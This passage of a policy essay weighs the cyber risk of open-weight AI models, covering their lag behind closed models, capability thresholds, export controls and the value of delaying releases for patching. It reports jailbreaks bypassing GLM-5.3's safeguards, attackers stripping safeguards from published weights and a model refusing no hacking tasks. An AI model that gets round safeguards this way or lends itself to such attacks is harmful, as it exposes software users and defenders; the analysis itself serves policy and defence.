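The estimates also say little about cost. At the developers' listed prices, AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with the cheap model for the price of one with the expensive one. If the cheap model had even a 2% chance each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

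$$1 - 0.98^{71} \approx 76\%$$

V4-Pro's true chance of success on a hard network may be zero, in which case more attempts won't help. A real defender might also notice the first few dozen attempts. But where an attacker can keep trying cheaply, an open model may be less far behind than its average score suggests.

If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model should match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's large jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now reproduced it on network attacks.

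### The three triggers applied to open models

A capability threshold can keep an open model out of attackers' hands only if officials apply it before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot's staged releases show there can be time for this. The British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of the weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was available as a service for weeks before its weights came out. But neither government had the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

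The threshold should also be stricter than for a hosted model. Other people may get more out of a published model later, with better prompts, better tools or further training, and nobody can respond by withdrawing it. If *s* is its test score, *g* the gain that others might add and *T* the most ability that officials will tolerate, publication is safe only when

$$s + g < T$$

If the limit is 50% and the possible gain is 15 points, the developer should withhold any model that scores 35% or more. Nobody knows the gain, *g*, in advance, but it is probably above zero, since AISI thinks its quick setup slightly underestimates what open models can do.

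Jailbreaks are a poor trigger for restricting open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. That result is useful to a company choosing a model for customer service, but an attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove safeguards to use it for them. Publishing weights has much the same effect as publishing a universal jailbreak that nobody can fix. A government that applied a jailbreak rule consistently would have to restrict every open model capable enough to be dangerous, which would make the rule a capability threshold.

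Safeguards still matter when a company hosts an open model for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often better placed to deal with misuse. They could do more, since Ament and colleagues built their Firefox attacks without triggering a refusal or safeguard at any provider, including Z.ai. Moonshot's licence requires some large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which could include rules on monitoring. But the licence exempts companies that run the model for themselves, and criminals would ignore it.

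A developer-based trigger reaches only companies that a government has power over. Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most capable open models are Chinese. Washington could stop Amazon from publishing a model, and the EU could make Mistral stop distributing one, but neither could retrieve copies already downloaded. Bans on Chinese developers' products mostly affect law-abiding users at home. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open models of its own to give users an alternative to Chinese ones. That might help businesses, but an attacker would presumably keep using whichever model refused the fewest requests.

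China's government has power over Moonshot and Z.ai, and may eventually use it. President Xi Jinping said in July that China must encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these goals. Beijing has its own reason to be careful, because Chinese companies and public services also run software that these models can break into.

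### How existing US rules treat open models

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, announced on 13 January 2025, required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted published models, as Lennart Heim of RAND pointed out on a Lawfare podcast. This followed export law's general exemption for published information, and requiring a licence to export something that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But the exemption also let developers escape the control by publishing the weights, which is the outcome that a control on weights most needs to prevent. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Reddie wrote in June 2026 that the Commerce Department wasn't enforcing the control on weights.

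The White House's unpublished framework of August 2026 reportedly covers only closed models too. There are practical reasons for leaving out open models. The scheme is voluntary, and Chinese developers are unlikely to join. American open models may all be below the threshold, and officials can test a published model without its developer's help.

But a test after publication is too late to keep the model from attackers, so the framework leaves out the models that most need an early review. It also creates a poor incentive, because under the reported definition an American company could avoid an upcoming 30-day review of a closed model by announcing that it would publish the weights. Few companies would give away an expensive model only to avoid a review, but one that was already undecided about publishing might.

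An August article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right for American developers. For a very capable model, though, keeping the weights private may be the only way to reduce the risk enough, and the requirement would then amount to a ban on publishing that model.

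American courts might treat a ban on releasing model weights as a restriction on speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The essay *Responsibility follows control* would allow the government to block a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only when safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. The essay accepts that publication is effectively irreversible. That is a reason to require less certainty than usual before blocking a release, because a government that waits for proof may not act until the weights are out.

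### Where export controls might still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where a few companies control something many others need, such as advanced chips.

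Chips are the clearest example, because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish, and officials can count and trace them. Access to closed models may be another. Some Trump administration officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models and suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation. If distillation has shortened the lag, American companies could lengthen it by detecting and blocking the accounts used for it. An order like the one against Fable 5 would be a crude way to do this, because it would also cut off everyone else.

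Hosting is harder to control. American cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous open model or could check who its users are, but those users could move to a foreign host.

Nobody seems to have answered Khawam directly, but critics have made several related objections. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. An article in Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be porous and would damage American innovation and influence. It recommends instead assessing each model's risks and choosing how to release it based on them. These are good objections to controlling published weights, which Khawam doesn't expect to work either, but they don't rule out controls on chips.

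Another Just Security article accepts that controls on chip-making equipment impose costs and delays, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. A control that only held open models back by three more months would still be useful if defenders could use that time.

### Whether restricting closed models is pointless

Critics of restrictions argue that keeping a closed model from the public does little except inconvenience defenders if attackers will have an equally capable open model within months. Cody makes a version of this argument in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), taking the reversal of the June order as a sign of how hard such a restriction is to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. The argument was also a strong point in the security experts' open letter about Fable 5. But when a closed model is ahead of every open one,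 the critics have to show that a delay of several months is worth very little.

The delay has some value even if defenders do nothing with it, since attacks that start five months later do five months less damage. It is worth more if defenders use the time to fix things. Suppose they find a flaw with a restricted model, and the number of machines still exposed to it halves every *h* months. If an open model arrives after *L* months, the share still exposed is

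$$2^{-L/h}$$

If the number of exposed machines halves every month, only about 3% are still exposed after a five-month lag, compared with 75% if it halves every year. The same delay can therefore be very valuable for browsers, which update themselves, but nearly useless for old hospital equipment that nobody patches.

Defenders used the delay after Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that more than 10,000 were found through Project Glasswing. That count comes from Anthropic, and the benefit depends on how many of the fixes reached users.

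The Firefox experiment shows how a fix can help attackers. Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix a week before users receive it, and an attacker with an open model needs two days to turn it into an exploit. Users are exposed for five days to a flaw that the attacker might never have found without the fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them faster. If software makers don't do this, some flaws that defenders find before capable open models arrive will become targets as soon as those models are available.

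Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and he had seen little change more than a month after its release. A run of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is now "nervous about it" and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He also notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a hacker who can break Firefox must still get people to visit the page that carries the exploit.

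His caution about dramatic predictions seems fair, but the calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done. By August defenders had had four months to fix flaws, which an earlier leak would have denied them. The quiet autumn he first described could mean either that the danger had been exaggerated or that the delay had worked. A month is also too short to judge, because victims often discover break-ins late. The NCSC dates its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, though the timing alone doesn't show that attackers were using GLM-5.3.

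Critics of the restrictions can be right only if at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that attackers can already get the particular ability from an open model. The second is that fixes reach users so slowly that a few months make little difference, and the attacks delayed matter less than the harm to defenders who lose access. The first condition may now hold for Mythos 5 in attacks on networks like AISI's new ranges. It doesn't hold for GPT-6 Astra, because no open model is known to have completed Zero Energy. Whether the second holds depends on the software.

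Supporters are right only if the restriction holds, meaning that nobody steals the weights or closes the gap early through distillation. Enough defenders must also have access to the model while attackers lack it, and those defenders must install their fixes before an equally capable open model is released. Glasswing and OpenAI's access programmes for vetted defenders are meant to provide that access. The June order failed to meet the access condition because the shutdown also locked out the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.
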